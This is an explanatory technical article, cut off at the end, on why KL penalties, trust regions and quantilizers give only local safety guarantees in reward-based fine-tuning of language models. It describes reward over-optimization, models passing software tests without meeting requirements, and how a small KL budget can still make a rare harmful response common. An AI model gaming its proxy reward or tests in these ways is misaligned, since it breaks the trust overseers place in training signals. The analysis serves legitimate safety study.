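# Safety guarantees that hold only locally, and what breaks when a model moves outside them

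## What makes a safety guarantee local?

A local guarantee is a claim about a system's behaviour that someone has proved or tested near a reference point, and that weakens or stops holding farther away. Many assurances that developers give about AI systems are local. For example, an image classifier may come with a proof that no change below a certain size to a given photograph will alter its label. This proof covers only that photograph and its near neighbours. A developer may also report that a language model refused every dangerous request in a test set of several thousand, but that result covers only requests like those in the set.

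A local guarantee has four parts: a reference point, a distance from it, an error term and a set of premises. In the earlier example, the reference point is the photograph and the distance is the size of the change to the pixels. The error term is the part of the true quantity that a local approximation leaves out. It can grow with the distance, and the guarantee is only as good as the bound on it. The premises are the assumptions behind the proof or measurement, for instance that the network in the product is the one the proof describes. The points within a stated distance of the reference point, where the guarantee holds, form its valid region. A claim that leaves out one of these parts is hard to use. For example, a reader told only that a model "stays safe under small changes" can't tell whether a particular change is small.

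Several things can move away from the reference point. The input can move, as when someone alters a photograph or rewords a request. The policy's outputs can move when further training makes a language model give some responses more often and others less. The weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, can move too. The distribution of data can also shift, for example when a model that its developer tested on short conversations is used for long software projects. These movements are related, but a bound on one doesn't bound the others unless someone shows how they are linked. A small change in the weights can alter behaviour a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in another, a difference in sensitivity that the Fisher information matrix measures. And a model whose weights never change can still receive data unlike anything in its tests.

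### Language models, rewards and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, which trains machine learning systems by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this description in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

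Developers train such a model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it (train it further towards a narrower aim). The usual way to fine-tune with human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out in three stages. First, the model learns to imitate responses that people wrote, and a frozen copy of it typically becomes the reference policy. Second, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model, a second network that scores each response, to their choices. If one response scores d points higher than the other, the fitted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 50% for d = 0 and 88% for d = 2. Third, reinforcement learning raises the model's average score, while a penalty on KL divergence discourages departures from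 the reference policy.

The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which is what people care about but can't use directly in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes the hope that raising the expected proxy reward will also raise the expected true reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can fail. In its setting, the reward model learns from comparisons between responses produced by the reference policy. As fine-tuning continues, the language model may drift towards responses that those comparisons did not cover, where the scores are inaccurate. Over-optimization means raising the proxy reward until the true reward stalls or falls. The reference point here is the reference policy, and the distance from it is between two probability distributions.

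### Measuring distance between distributions

Three measures are in common use. Write Q for the reference distribution and P for the new one. For distributions on a finite set, *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) gives the definitions as sums over outcomes x:

- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|
- KL divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))
- Chi-squared divergence: χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)²

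Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and it never exceeds 1. KL divergence is the average of log(P/Q) under P, in nats (units for natural logarithms). Chi-squared is the variance of P/Q under the reference distribution, Q. Huang and colleagues multiply it by ½, so their chi-squared figures are half those given here.

Suppose a reference policy gives an ordinary response to some prompt 99 times in 100 and a rare one the other time. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the rare response.

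| New probability of the rare response | TV | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | χ²(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 24.3 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 4.61 | infinite | 99 |

KL is not symmetric. In the last row it is 4.61 nats in one direction and infinite in the other, because the new policy never gives the ordinary answer. KL also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. It is 0.17 nats from 0.01 to 0.11 and 0.47 nats from 0.11 to 0.50, but 1.61 nats from 0.01 directly to 0.50. KL adds up token by token over a long response, so an average drift of 0.0001 nats per token comes to about 0.4 nats over 4,096 tokens.

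For very small moves, the choice of measure matters less, since most divergences of this family behave locally like chi-squared, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes. For large moves, KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the inequality KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), which holds with equality in the last row of the table, but there is no similar upper bound on chi-squared in terms of KL. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to one in a hundred, KL is only 0.08 nats. Chi-squared is about 100, as large as for a policy that always gives a response whose reference probability is one in a hundred.

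### How the error grows

The simplest bound comes from Taylor's theorem. If we know a function's value and slope at one point, we can approximate the function nearby with a straight line. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, then at distance s the true slope differs from the starting slope by at most Ls. Adding up these differences from 0 to r gives an error of at most L r²/2. The same bound holds in many dimensions; *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) states its upper half as the "descent lemma". With L = 10, a step of 0.1 allows an error of 0.05, while a step ten times as long allows an error of 5, which is a hundred times as large.

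This is enough to work out a valid region. Suppose the slope at the reference point is 1, L is again 10, and we want to guarantee an increase. A step of length r gains at least r − 5r², which is positive for steps shorter than 0.2 and largest at r = 0.1, where the guaranteed gain is 0.05. At r = 1, the bound allows a loss of up to 4. The function may still have risen, but the slope at the start is no longer evidence that it did.

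The constant L must hold along the whole path, and curvature at the starting point does not determine the curvature further out. L is often unknown. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied simulated robots that search for the plans a learned reward model scores highest and carry out a weighted average of them. Their bound on the return lost by averaging contains L, which is unknown for tasks where the robot touches things. So they measured the loss directly and found it to be at most 0.05 standard deviations of return, except on one task, where it reached 0.15.

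The other bound concerns averages, and is the more important one for reward models. Let e be the error of the proxy reward on a response (proxy minus true), and let w = P/Q be the factor by which the new policy raises or lowers that response's probability. Because w − 1 averages to zero under Q,

E_P[e] − E_Q[e] = E_Q[(w − 1)(e − E_Q[e])].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of w − 1 is √χ², and that of e − E_Q[e] is s, the standard deviation of the error under the reference. The average error can therefore change by at most s√χ². Statisticians call this the Chapman–Robbins bound (*Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification*, 2016). Bakshi and Bose show that no smaller bound holds if only the error's spread is known. In the worst case, the error overrates each option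 in proportion to the extra weight that the new distribution puts on it.

With a spread of 0.2, a chi-squared of 1 allows the average error to change by up to 0.2, and a chi-squared of 99 allows about 2. Neither chi-squared value is unusual. Spreading all the weight evenly over the k best-scoring of N samples gives a chi-squared of N/k − 1, so keeping the better half gives 1 and keeping the single best of 100 gives 99. The rare response from the table illustrates the worst case. Suppose the proxy is exactly right on the ordinary answer and 2.01 too high on the rare one. Under the reference policy, the error averages 0.02 with a spread of 0.2, so the proxy would look excellent in any test on that policy's own output. The average error rises to 2.01 under the policy that always gives the rare response.

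A tighter bound holds if such rare, large errors can be ruled out. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the average of exp(t(e − E_Q[e])), where e is the proxy's error, is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. The average error then changes by at most σ√(2·KL). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof for normally distributed rewards, which also works for errors. An information-theoretic inequality limits the change to KL/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and choosing the best t gives the result. For the single best of 100 samples, KL is log 100, or 4.61 nats. With σ = 0.2, the bound is 0.61, less than a third of the chi-squared bound.

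### Three ways to fail

If the system leaves the valid region, the guarantee stops applying, but the system doesn't necessarily fail. Bakshi and Bose's experiments include examples of both outcomes. For a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, they trained a reward model on 500 synthetic comparisons, and it ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly. Under hard search, the drawer still stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs, and in a recorded episode the arm went to a part of the workspace that the training data didn't cover. On a window-opening task, most of the states were outside the data even without search, yet search still improved the true return.

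A guarantee can fail inside its region if one of its premises is false. In the rare-response example, someone who sees a spread of 0.2 might assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.2. They would then compute a limit of 0.12 for the policy that gives the rare response 11% of the time, but the actual change is 0.20. Monitoring the distance more closely would not have helped, because the policy has moved only 0.17 nats and the mistake is in the assumption about tails. The correct σ for this error is about 0.66. Premises about software can also be false. Guarantees for reinforcement learning usually assume that the probabilities used in training are those of the policy that produced the data. Qi and colleagues point out that language-model training often uses one program to generate text and another to compute updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same tokens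 even with identical weights.

A bound can also be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to exclude anything. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving the surrogate objective, which estimates a new policy's performance from data gathered by an old one. If the KL divergence between the two policies is at most δ at every token of a response of T tokens, a classical bound limits the error of the estimate to T(T − 1)δ. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, this limit is 1,677, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. Bringing it down to 1 would require δ to be below 0.00000006. The paper derives tighter bounds, but even the best of them gives 8.2 for the same δ when the divergence over the whole response is 0.01 nats, which still excludes nothing. The estimate may still be accurate, but any confidence in it has to come from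 something other than these bounds.

A shorter step fixes the first failure and sometimes the third. A better theorem may also help with the third. The only protection against a false premise is to test it.

### Guarantees and habits

Some common methods use terms from theorems without meeting the theorems' conditions. "Trust region" is the clearest example. Strictly, a trust region is a neighbourhood of the current policy where the surrogate objective is reliable, and methods that keep every update inside a suitable one are proven never to reduce performance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning, is based on the same idea but replaces the limit on distance between the old and new policies with a check that takes less compute. For each sampled token, PPO removes the incentive to change the probability further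 once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

Qi and colleagues show that this check tracks distance only loosely. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808 and can pass, although 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and triggers the clip, although less than 1% of the total has moved. Total variation is half the average of |ratio − 1| over all tokens, weighted by their old probabilities, but PPO checks the ratio of only one sampled token. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 result that clipping fails to bound KL divergence. PPO may still be a sensible choice because it is simple and has performed well in experiments on particular models and tasks, but the proof of steady improvement does not cover it.

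*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the KL penalty in RLHF as a trust-region penalty that keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. The penalty discourages distance but sets no fixed limit on it, so the policy can still move far away if doing so raises the proxy reward enough. How far it can go depends on the weight of the penalty and on how large the rewards can get.

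## What does a KL penalty on fine-tuning guarantee?

A KL penalty limits how far fine-tuning can move a model for a given gain in proxy reward. Fine-tuning with the penalty tries to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy, r is the proxy reward and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each nat of divergence costs β units of reward. The reference policy pays no penalty, so any policy that does at least as well on J must have a KL divergence of at most its gain in proxy reward divided by β. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the value that Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used in *Retaining by Doing*, the limit is 20 nats. As the calculations below show, 20 nats is a very long way.

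### The best policy under the penalty

For each prompt, the policy that maximizes J is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where y is a response and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this in a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

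J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1.

The formula shows how weak a typical penalty can be. If one response scores d points more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the first rather than the second by exp(d/β). With β = 0.05 and a one-point difference, that factor is about 485 million. Suppose the reference policy gives a response that scores 1 point only once in a million tries, and everything else scores 0. The optimal policy gives the 1-point response 99.8% of the time, at a divergence of 13.8 nats.

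Training may stop well short of this optimum, so a developer can't work out from β alone how far a particular model has moved. The limits in the rest of this section depend on the divergence K that a run has reached.

### What a KL budget allows a rare event to do

Take any event that a developer wants to keep rare, such as a response with instructions for making a weapon. Let p be its probability under the reference policy and q its probability after fine-tuning. If we sort all responses into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't, and compare only the totals, the divergence can't go up. This is the data-processing inequality. It gives

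q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The left side increases as q rises above p, so the highest possible q is the one that makes the two sides equal.

| KL budget K (nats) | Highest q if p is 1 in 1,000 | Highest q if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 4.6 | 75% | 38% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

Even a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows a one-in-a-million event to become about 12,000 times more likely, because a huge probability ratio adds little to the KL divergence if the event remains uncommon.

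A policy can reach these limits. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows that the full divergence equals the left side of the inequality plus the divergences within two groups of responses, those with the event and those without it. The within-group terms vanish if fine-tuning changes how often the event happens but not the relative probabilities inside each group. The optimal policy changes in this way when the proxy reward adds a fixed bonus for the event and scores all other responses equally. A reward model with one simple flaw could therefore produce the worst case.

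Cruder bounds are common in work on safe fine-tuning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives Pinsker's inequality, which says that no event's probability can change by more than √(K/2). At 0.1 nats, this allows an increase of 22 percentage points, while the exact calculation for a one-in-a-million event allows only 1.2. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds the rate of harmful responses by the reference policy's rate plus √(2K). At 1 nat, this bound is more than 141% and so rules nothing out, while the exact limit for a one-in-a-million event is 9.5%.

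K is usually an average over prompts, which can hide large local changes. An average of 0.1 nats is compatible with 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the others. On that one prompt, the probability of the one-in-a-million event could reach 76%. The average also covers only a particular set of prompts, and *ThinkSafe* states that its analysis does not establish that preserved behaviour carries over to a different distribution of prompts. Every limit here also depends on p, so it is of little use if the reference policy already misbehaves often.

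The same inequality also restricts useful changes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which is about training models on mathematics, applies it to correct solutions. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that solves it half the time must have a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats from the reference. The bound is the same for skills and faults, so a KL budget that rules out a new fault also rules out an equally rare skill.

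### Quantilizers limit every event

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called a quantilizer, which puts a much stronger limit on rare events (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, keeping their relative probabilities. If the fraction is 1%, each action in that fraction becomes 100 times as likely and the probability of every other action drops to zero, so no event can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

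The KL divergence of this quantilizer from its base distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. It multiplies the probability of every response it keeps by the same factor of 100, so a one-in-a-million event stays at or below 0.01%. A policy constrained only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats can raise the same event to 38%. It can put almost all of its divergence into that event, making it about 380,000 times as likely, while the other responses fall to 62% of their former probability.

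*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) identifies the extra assumption needed for a KL limit to bound how much more likely an event can become. The paper compares a model with a "safe" one that never saw a particular copyrighted work. If the log-ratio of their probabilities never exceeds k bits, no event is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. KL measures only the average log-ratio. An average of k gives a similar bound only if the log-ratio is usually close to k, and that bound includes an added term for the times when it isn't. The 38% example violates this assumption because the log-ratio is 12.9 nats for the bad event and −0.5 nats for everything else, so it is never near its average of 4.6 nats.

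Taylor also proved a guarantee about costs that the utility function leaves out. If those costs are never negative, the expected cost of a 1% quantilizer is at most 100 times that of its base distribution, and no other strategy with the same cost guarantee achieves higher expected utility. Carey (2019) dropped the assumption about costs in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The guarantee still holds if the hidden part of the reward can be positive but has an upper limit. If hidden gains are unlimited, the base distribution may look acceptable on average only because large gains offset large harms, and a quantilizer might select the harms. Only pure imitation of the base distribution then has a guarantee, unless hidden losses are limited, in which case pure optimization has one too.

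Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, with a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In pinball, for example, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed not to want. Ordinary reinforcement learning got high proxy scores but poor true performance in all three tasks. The quantilizers had better true performance, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in one task, making a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. In pinball, the only task where the theorem applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that these quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

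The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. Three successive choices, each allowed a hundredfold increase in probability, can together make a particular sequence a million times as likely. It is also unclear how to train a quantilizer, which one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI called an open problem in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter. Sampling is a partial solution. If a program draws 100 responses and returns the one with the highest score, a bad response can be returned only if it was among the 100, so its probability rises at most a hundredfold. This requires generating 100 responses for each one used.

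### Does staying close protect the true reward?

A limit on events doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning makes a model better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small, exact example with five possible responses, where the proxy greatly overrates two rare, poor ones. The true reward averages 0.31 under the reference policy. As the penalty weight β falls, the optimal policy moves away from the reference, and the true reward peaks at 0.67 when β is about 0.17 and the divergence is about 1.2 nats. At β = 0.05, with the penalty still in force, the optimal policy's divergence is 2.7 nats. Its proxy reward has risen to 0.92, but its true reward has dropped to 0.40.

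In a second version, the proxy overrates the response that the reference policy already gives most often, and the true reward falls from the start. Distance from the reference alone therefore doesn't determine which policy is riskier. Wahi gives another case where a policy 0.013 nats from the reference has a larger proxy error than one 0.28 nats away, because the nearer policy moved towards the overrated response and the farther one moved away from it.

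If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, fine-tuning changes the average error by at most M√(K/2), where K is the KL divergence in nats. The change can't exceed M anyway, so this bound is vacuous when K is 2 or more. The sharper bound for sub-Gaussian errors, σ√(2K), can still be useful there, but it fails for errors with heavier tails.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward. The researchers used 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train and test proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter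 model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the true reward gained:

- Choosing the best of n samples: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond twice that distance the model is worse than at the start. This first curve was chosen from data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The second curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right very close to the reference policy.

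Most of the reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty. In a separate set of runs with penalties of different strengths, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the true reward. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early. The theory predicts the higher proxy reward, since the optimal policy earns the most proxy reward possible at its KL, but it gives no such guarantee for the true reward. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

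"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization, so a KL budget that works for one method can't be assumed to work for another. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy reward or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot.

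Over-optimization doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for π* to train a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarization, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. As KL grew, the quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. With the looser KL budgets, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

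### How large a budget can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons. The expected gain over the reference policy is then at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

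where p now stands for the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The K in this formula comes from the limit on how much a policy can gain by moving K nats. The other term comes from counting the responses that the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the top response among the 2pM, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

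Picking the best of n responses takes about log n nats, so the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the useful budget is about 8.7 nats and the gain is at most 4.2σ. Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats to the budget and 0.5σ to the maximum gain.

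The theorem doesn't imply that the true reward falls beyond this point. A proxy that scored each response by its expected true reward, given the data, would give unfamiliar responses average scores, and optimizing it further would do no harm. The danger is a proxy that gives high scores to responses the data provide no information about.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The comparisons covered up to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of responses for each, so M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses. They either picked the response the proxy scored highest from samples of different sizes or reweighted all the responses by the formula for π*. For each M, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any amount of optimization.

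A curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when about a third of them were flipped. Curves in M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about as well as one in √(log M), so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

These results concern the height of the peak. The rule for choosing K rests on the theorem, which assumes normally distributed rewards, but the four prompts the researchers examined had skewed rewards. Finding the peak also required the true reward, which a developer doesn't normally have. The experiments used no human labels and didn't train any language model on the proxy's scores.

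### Drift and forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that KL on the new task predicts much of this damage, even though measuring it requires no data from the old tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. Others used reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the reinforcement learning runs forgot much less.

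To look for the cause of forgetting, the researchers built a task small enough that they could train many networks to completion. Each network learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and they measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. Supervised training on the correct labels closest in KL to the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. For the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation.

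These figures use KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀). In the small task, KL(π‖π₀) did nearly as well, at 93%.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on other tasks, including two safety datasets. One Llama model reached a KL of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and lost nothing on the other tasks. A Qwen model trained by imitation on general knowledge lost 14 percentage points with a KL of only 3.0. KL on the new task may be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't reliably bound how much a model will forget.

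They also ran reinforcement learning with β = 0.05 and with no penalty. Gains and forgetting were similar, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Their other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model learns from its own current responses. Supervised training also reduced forgetting substantially when the model generated new responses to train on at the start of each pass through the data.

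### Do developers still use the penalty?

The KL penalty is still normal in reinforcement learning for language models, and Chen and colleagues describe it as typical in 2026. But some training recipes omit it for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In this training, a program can often check whether the answer is correct, so there may be no learned reward model to over-optimize. Developers may also want the model to move far from the reference policy, since making a rare solution common takes several nats of KL divergence.

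A program that checks answers can still be an imperfect proxy. As Wahi notes, software tests check only some of the requirements, and a model can learn to pass the tests without meeting the rest. Without the penalty, the objective does not discourage moving away from the reference policy, although stopping early or limiting the size of each update can still slow the drift. A developer who drops the penalty can still measure K after training, and the limit on rare events applies just as it would with the penalty, because it depends only on the final policy.

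## When does staying close in KL fail to keep a model safe?

A small KL divergence limits how common a rare event can become, but relying on it for safety also requires four assumptions, any of which can be false while the divergence is small. The proxy's errors must not be so large that a few rare responses dominate the average score. The reference policy must behave well. KL must capture the kind of drift that does harm, and the training code must actually penalize KL.

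### Rare responses with enormous scores

The bound σ√(2K) on the change in a proxy's average error holds only if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what can happen when the tails are heavier. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

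Let p(t) be the probability that a response from the reference policy gets a proxy score above t. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t, and build a policy that scores above t with probability c/t, keeping the relative probabilities the same among responses that score above t and among the rest. The high scores contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average. The KL divergence is at most (c/t)·ln(1/p(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain in proxy reward stays at about c or more. Since c can be any number, no KL budget above zero limits the proxy reward.

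With c = 10, the proxy gain in every row of the table is about 15 for the heavy tail and about 10 for the light one.

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL if p(t) = 1/t³ | KL if p(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

The construction also works for language models, because for any distribution over whole responses, some rule for choosing tokens produces it. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't rise much at a small KL. The policy then earns a huge proxy reward but is no better than the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This wastes training rather than causing harm. Harm is possible if rare responses can be enormously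 bad, because the same construction can then produce a large average loss at a small KL.

This loophole doesn't exist if the proxy reward is light-tailed under the reference policy. A limit on KL then also limits the proxy gain, which shrinks to zero as the KL does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's expected true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls towards zero, provided that the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, both terms are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

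Light tails are not enough unless the proxy's error is also independent of the true reward, which is a strong condition. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution and the proxy equals the true reward, except that it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from these middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence like this explains the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

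To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores looked roughly normally distributed when the smaller model rated random strings of tokens and when the larger one rated text from a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to be a problem for these two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

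Even with heavy tails, training might not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together. A developer can also rule the problem out by limiting the proxy reward to a fixed range, but this is a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading program with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### A reference policy that only imitates a trusted one

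Developers usually want a model to stay close to the behaviour of people they trust, but the reference policy is only an imitation of those people. KL violates the triangle inequality, so being close to the imitation doesn't imply being close to the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give a two-outcome example in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). Suppose a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from person to imitator is 0.005 nats. A fine-tuned policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

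Imitation training minimizes KL(person‖imitator), which penalizes a model heavily for missing things that people do, but only lightly for occasionally doing things people would never do. Reinforcement learning can then make those extra behaviours common.

Their main theorem supports the same point for an idealized imitator. The imitator gives every computable way of predicting the person's actions a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length in bits of the program that computes it, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as the person acts. Under the theorem, if something happens that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward from then on, at a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about D bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). D is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets the target reward, plus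 a small constant.

The proof pairs each predictor with an altered copy that makes the same predictions until the new event happens, and from then on predicts that the person will act to maximize the reward. The copy's program is at most D bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−D) times the original's. No amount of data from before the event changes this ratio, because the two predictors agree on all of it. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least roughly 2^(−D), and a policy that adopts this behaviour has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about D bits.

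The limit doesn't depend on how carefully the person behaved. More training data helps only because, as simple events happen for the first time, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex. That complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

No real system performs this kind of inference, and the policy in the theorem is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour, which is an assumption. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the mechanism on a language model. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model trained only to predict text, played a teacher talking to a student. The same model wrote the student's replies, and the teacher's reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive those replies were. They first used the usual fixed KL penalty per token, but it was too weak to matter once the teacher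 found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to restrain the teacher also prevented learning. They then set a hard limit on KL for the whole conversation, testing limits of 10 and 20 nats.

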